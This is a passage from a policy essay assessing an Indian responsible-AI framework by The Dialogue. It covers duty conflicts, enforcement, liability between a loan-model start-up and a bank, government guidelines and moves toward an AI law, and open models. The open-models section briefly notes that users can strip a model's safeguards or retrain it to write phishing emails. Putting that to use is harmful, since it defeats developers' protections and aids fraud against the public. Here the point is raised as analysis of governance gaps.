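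The additions include accuracy, IP protection, future-proofing, and the training duties for deployers and the public. Several respond to generative AI, which Satish and Syal did not have to deal with in 2021. But the framework has no separate principle for challenging a decision, even though NITI Aayog had wanted an affordable way to complain. The Dialogue filled this gap in a follow-up report co-authored by Shekar. According to Sahiba (2024), in *Navigating the AI Horizon*, the report has nine principles, including both accountability and contestability, and applies them to finance and healthcare.

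The framework draws its principles from many sources, including NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy, which predates the seven principles, and texts from the OECD, the G20, the EU, NIST, UNESCO and several governments. The authors add that some principles, especially those for deployers and the public, came from research. They don't show which source supports which principle, so a reader can't tell whether a particular duty has wide international support or is their own idea.

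### When two duties conflict

Some of these duties conflict, and the action points do little to reconcile the need for diverse data with copyright. At the data stage, the IP entry mainly covers protecting the developer's own assets, through measures such as patents and non-disclosure agreements. The IP entries don't mention respecting other people's copyright until the next stage, when the developer may already have collected the material.

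The conflict between differential privacy and the representation of small groups also remains. Suppose the start-up adds random noise that typically changes a count by about 10. This hardly matters in a group of 20,000 borrowers, but in a group of 40 it could hide a serious problem or make one appear where none exists. The authors recommend differential privacy "without causing unintended consequences of underrepresentation", which acknowledges the difficulty but doesn't help the start-up choose how much noise to add.

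The framework does not address a similar conflict between fairness and data minimisation. At the planning stage, it calls for developers to use information about caste, religion, gender and income to look for discrimination, but at the data stage, it calls for them to avoid collecting sensitive personal information whenever possible. The start-up can't check whether its model treats Dalit farmers fairly unless it knows, or can estimate, which farmers are Dalit.

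Under the awareness principle, developers must confront trade-offs, but the framework doesn't rank its principles or explain who should decide between them. The paper presents its action points as preliminary and acknowledges that each principle would need a separate study. A single ranking for every use of AI would probably be a mistake, since a hospital may need to keep sensitive data that a shop should delete. But for a particular use such as farm lending, someone has to decide whether the start-up may ask about caste, and the framework leaves that decision to the start-up.

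## Putting the framework into force in India, and its reception

The framework's action points are not binding, so a bank could agree with all ten principles that apply to it without changing anything it does. In the paper's last chapter, Shekar and colleagues leave enforcement to the government. They want it to coordinate India's regulators, promote the framework abroad and give companies a commercial reason to follow it.

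### Many regulators now, one law later

The authors worry most that if several regulators oversee AI, some might ignore the framework and others might interpret it in different ways. Companies would then be unsure what to comply with, or could arrange their business to fall under the most lenient regulator. The authors' long-term ideal is therefore a single AI law, and in June 2023 they understood that the government was planning one. Until such a law exists, they want high-level coordination between two groups of rules.

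The first group consists of laws that apply in every sector, such as data protection, consumer protection, competition and copyright law. The government would start by settling on one definition of AI, so that companies know which laws cover them. It would then remove overlaps and conflicts, and extend older laws to recognise the framework. For example, the data protection law requires some companies to appoint a privacy officer. Such a company may also have an officer for problems with AI, including privacy, and coordinated rules could settle how the two divide their duties.

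The paper cites the Financial Sector Legislative Reforms Commission, which proposed consolidating India's financial laws, as a precedent. It isn't an encouraging one, because Parliament never enacted the draft Indian Financial Code that the commission published in 2013.

The proposal is more practical for the second group, sector rules. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) already licenses some financial technology firms directly and regulates others through the banks that use them. In the framework's terms, the regulator controls a developer by regulating its deployer. In the farm-loan example, the RBI could forbid the bank to use a credit model unless the start-up hands over its test results for each district. The user guide, which the framework says developers "may" write, would become a condition of sale. The framework doesn't propose these requirements, but its example shows how a regulator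 could impose them without waiting for an AI law.

This only works where a strong sector regulator exists. No equivalent of the RBI oversees employers that screen job applicants with AI, so regulating them would have to rely mostly on general laws.

### Forums abroad and audits at home

Shekar's paper proposes that India present the framework in four international settings: the Global Partnership on AI, which India chaired in 2023; the Quad, a grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia; UNESCO, where 193 countries had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics; and the OECD Development Centre. It argues that countries' existing agreement on most principles could start a conversation about the framework.

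That reasoning fits poorly with the rest of the paper, since a forum can agree on fairness without deciding who has to do what. The paper also proposes giving each country discretion over how it applies the framework, as long as the interpretations don't differ too much. A company selling the same model in three countries could still face three different divisions of duties.

Under the proposal for India, an independent agency would audit developers and deployers against the principles assigned to each. The government, or a body it authorises, would accredit companies at a nominal cost, giving them an advantage over competitors without accreditation. The process would have to be open enough to trust while protecting trade secrets. The standard is also meant to be "aspirational", so that companies keep improving how their systems treat people.

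Accreditation could work well for customers who can't judge quality themselves, such as a small rural bank. But an auditor needs to know what counts as a pass, and the action points contain almost no thresholds. Two honest auditors could examine the same loan model and disagree about whether its developer had consulted enough farmers. A voluntary scheme will also attract the more careful companies first, and the framework includes no penalty for companies that don't join.

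### Who pays when two parties are at fault

The framework's most serious omission concerns legal liability. Under a heading about "distributed accountability", it says governments should recognise that parties have different responsibilities and liabilities, depending on the impact and harm they could cause. It doesn't explain how a court would turn this into a judgment.

Suppose the start-up's model underestimates how likely women farmers are to repay because its data contained few of them. The start-up warns the bank in its user guide, but the bank's staff never read the warning. The bank refuses a loan to a woman who would have repaid it, and she misses the planting season and loses 100,000 rupees. As with the tables of causes, the framework can show that both parties neglected a duty, but not how much of the loss each one caused. Basing liability on potential harm makes it harder to divide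 the loss, because a developer with thousands of customers could cause enormous harm and still be blameless in a particular case.

Even if a court divided accountability between the start-up and the bank, it would still need a rule for collecting the money. Suppose the farmer is owed 100,000 rupees and the court holds the start-up 60% responsible and the bank 40%, but the start-up has closed. If each party owes only its own share, the farmer receives 40,000 rupees. If the farmer can claim the whole sum from either party, the bank pays all 100,000, including the start-up's share.

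The Consumer Protection Act 2019, which the paper lists among the relevant Indian laws, offered a starting point for putting the framework into force. It has separate product liability rules for manufacturers, service providers and sellers. A seller can be liable, for instance, if it altered a product in a way that substantially caused the harm. A similar rule could cover a bank that retrains a model or uses it for a new purpose. The Act would need to be changed first, because it defines products as physical goods and excludes commercial and economic loss from its definition of harm, so a refused loan would probably not count.

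### The government's guidelines and the law it now wants

India did not pass a single AI law after 2023. In November 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued the India AI Governance Guidelines instead, and took the view that existing laws could handle most risks for the time being. The guidelines have seven principles:

1. Trust is the foundation
2. People first
3. Innovation over restraint
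4. Fairness and equity
5. Accountability
6. Understandable by design
7. Safety, resilience and sustainability

Shekar and colleagues assigned these principles to parties stage by stage. MeitY did not, but it did address how responsibility should be divided among the organisations that build, adapt, supply and use a system. It wanted the law to clarify how existing categories, such as "intermediary" in the Information Technology Act, apply to developers, deployers and users. It also recommended liability graded by a party's function, the level of risk and whether the party had exercised due diligence.

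The due diligence test improves on the 2023 paper because it gives a court specific facts to examine, such as whether the bank read the guide and whether the start-up tested the model on women applicants. The framework's action points could serve as a list of what a diligent developer or deployer would have done. The test still does not provide a formula for dividing the farmer's loss.

MeitY also planned an AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries and regulators, similar to what Shekar and colleagues had wanted. An earlier draft, which a government subcommittee released for consultation in January 2025, came even closer by recommending that AI be looked at across its lifecycle, with an "ecosystem view" of the parties involved.

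Resemblance is poor evidence that the 2023 paper influenced the government. The framework's stages came from the OECD and NIST, whose work officials could also have read. MeitY adapted the seven principles from an RBI committee's August 2025 report on AI in finance. A citation of the paper, or a consultation submission that officials visibly took up, would be much better evidence.

The government's position on legislation then changed during 2026. In February it amended its rules for online platforms to cover AI-generated content, and required platforms to remove such content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it. This requirement is much narrower than anything in the framework, but it specifies who must act, what they must do and by when. By July the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, was saying that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation",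 according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that he called for a "techno-legal solution" because, he said, legislation alone could not govern AI, and that he expected industry to take the main responsibility for tackling its risks. On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warrant a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) points out that the government had said only months earlier that it didn't need a law covering all sectors at that stage.

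On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the consultation paper's delay on recent advances in AI models, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. India may get the single law that Shekar and colleagues wanted, but nobody outside the government can yet tell how it would divide duties. Vaishnaw's term "industry" covers both the start-up and the bank, an ambiguity the framework was meant to remove.

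### Who has examined the framework

Four outside experts reviewed the paper before the conference:

- Reggie Townsend ran the data ethics practice at SAS and sat on a committee that advises the US president on AI.
- Mitisha Gaur, an engineer turned lawyer, had been an AI researcher at Italy's data protection authority.
- Archana G. Gulati had held senior posts in India's telecommunications department and its competition authority.
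- Ingrid Soares was a lawyer at Mattos Filho who specialised in AI governance for the private sector.

This is a respectable group, and Gulati's experience is particularly relevant to the proposals on coordinating regulators. However, the paper includes none of the reviewers' comments, so readers can't tell what they criticised or whether they agreed with the final version. The list also doesn't include anyone from a bank, hospital or school that would have to carry out the deployer's duties, or anyone speaking for the people affected.

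GigaNet's organisers thought the work worth discussing at their conference, but a conference paper of this kind couldn't establish that the framework can prevent harm.

Shekar and Sahiba's September 2023 article in CFO India, *Can AI be censored for causing exclusion, false predictions?*, is publicity for the framework rather than a response to it. It summarises two of the five harmful outcomes and connects the approach with the G20 leaders' New Delhi declaration. Finance executives are a sensible audience because their companies often deploy AI. But the article mainly explains how developers and deployers cause harm, and gives those executives none of the ten deployer principles to act on.

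The article is also more lenient towards AI than the paper's tables. It states that AI "is not harmful" and only replicates the biases of society and of the way people design algorithms. But the paper's privacy table includes the case of a developer who reuses personal data without permission, which is a wrong that has little to do with society's biases.

Nobody appears to have published an independent assessment or a trial of the framework. The closest thing to a second use is the later report on trustworthy AI in finance and healthcare that Sahiba described. Two of its four authors, Sahiba and Shekar, also wrote the 2023 paper, so the report shows The Dialogue continuing its own line of work and is not evidence that an outside organisation took it up.

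### From principles to a score

The Dialogue has since helped to build the Responsible AI Standard and Ethics (RAISE) Index, which companies can test themselves against. The index came out in 2026 alongside Aikam, an AI innovation body in the state of Telangana. Analytics India Magazine describes it as a way to turn responsible AI principles into measurable standards across the AI lifecycle. Digital Watch's *Telangana launches Aikam to scale AI deployment* presents the index as one part of a larger programme that also offers start-ups public datasets, computing power and investment.

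Shekar moderated a panel on responsible AI frameworks on 20 February 2026, at the end of India's AI summit. The opening speaker, from Aikam, said that Aikam and The Dialogue had worked on an index for about a year and a half. Digital Watch reports that the index combines requirements from the EU AI Act, NIST, Singapore and Britain in one assessment. Start-ups in Telangana can also test their systems on government data in a closed environment before releasing them.

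The speaker did not present the index as an application of the 2023 framework. The framework follows the lifecycle of a system, while the index adjusts its assessment to the maturity of the company. Still, an accreditation scheme would need a scored assessment, which the 2023 paper lacked. The index is in its first edition, so it is too early to know whether systems with high scores cause less harm.

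Karna Chokshi, a start-up founder on the panel, raised a practical difficulty for the framework's division of labour. Chokshi wanted developers to build safeguards into the product instead of putting them in a 200-page document. Controls would check the user's instructions, the system's use of other software, and its final output, and a person could step in when necessary. Chokshi's company had reportedly helped 30,000 organisations each set up AI voice agents for interviews within minutes.

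The framework makes deployers responsible for auditing a system for accessibility, training their staff and comparing results across groups. An employer who sets up an interviewing system in minutes has done none of this. Chokshi's approach is probably more realistic for small customers, and it would move much of the work back to developers.

Ankush Sabharwal, whose company sells AI systems to large organisations, described customers at the other extreme, who want the system on their own premises so that they control all the data. This is good for confidentiality, but the 2023 paper also calls for developers to monitor a system's effects throughout its working life, which they can't do if the customer lets no information out.

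### Open models and the missing developer

Open models make this problem much worse. Shekar and Meemansa Agarwal, a colleague at The Dialogue, discuss them in a chapter of Chandola and Sarma's *Democratising AI* (2026). Developers of open models typically let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. According to figures Shekar and Agarwal cite, developers released 65.8% of 2023's foundation models with open access. Foundation models are large, general models that others adapt for particular tasks.

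A company that offers a model only through its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer and fix a weakness for everyone at once. Shekar and Agarwal explain that a developer loses these powers after publishing the weights. Users can remove the safeguards or retrain the model to write phishing emails. The developer can release a safer version, but the old one will stay in circulation. It can also attach an ethical licence, but has no practical way to enforce it.

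The farm-loan start-up might build its system on an open model from a foreign laboratory and retrain it on repayment records, and the bank might then adjust it further. The bank would be both developer and deployer and have to follow both sets of principles, but the 2023 framework has no rule for dividing the developer's duties among the laboratory, the start-up and the bank.

Some of those duties make little sense for the laboratory, which can't consult Indian farmers about a loan system it doesn't know anyone will build. Others may be impossible for the start-up, such as recording where the training data came from. Shekar and Agarwal describe openness as a spectrum, and some models have public weights but little or no information about their training data. A start-up that uses one of these models can document the data it added, but not the much larger body of data the model was originally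 trained on.

The spectrum is more useful than a division into open and closed models because it shows which duties a later developer could perform. But some of the examples are unreliable. The chapter's table lists Mistral as a fully open model with clear documentation of its training data, which the company has not generally provided. It also places Grok among models with unpublished weights, although xAI had released the weights of Grok-1 in 2024.

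Shekar and Agarwal repeat the 2023 paper's concern that regulation can place too much responsibility on developers. They object to laws that would hold the original developer responsible for whatever a modified model produces. But many of their recommendations apply to that developer before release. They say it should test the model rigorously, release it in stages, let red teams try retraining it for harmful purposes, and consider removing dangerous material from the training data. It is sensible to focus on this stage because the developer loses control of the model after release.

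After release, the model's maintainers, its contributors and a rotating group of reviewers would share oversight. Community members could flag risks, and a national repository could collect incident reports. These measures would help people learn about problems sooner, but they would not stop someone who has already downloaded the model and ignores the community, so the enforcement gap that the chapter identifies mostly remains.

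The chapter extends the framework's concerns but is not presented as a revision. It doesn't cite the 2023 paper in its endnotes or use the seven stages. Shekar and Agarwal warn that responsible AI methods designed around companies may suit open-source projects badly. That warning applies to the 2023 framework, which includes boards, named managers and procurement checks that a group of volunteers maintaining a model may not have.

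In another chapter of the volume, Sukriti, of the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, gives the public a very different role. Sukriti would involve affected people when developers define the problem, collect data, choose and train the model, deploy it and monitor it. The law could make this participation compulsory, and participants could have a share in decisions.

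In the 2023 framework, by contrast, a developer can disregard what it hears in a consultation. Under Sukriti's approach, the farmers could influence which records the start-up uses and whether the bank keeps the model after a bad season. That would cost more, take longer, and be hard to organise for an open model with users all over the world. It looks feasible for a loan system in one region, and it would be more useful to the farmer who never uses the software than a duty to attend webinars.
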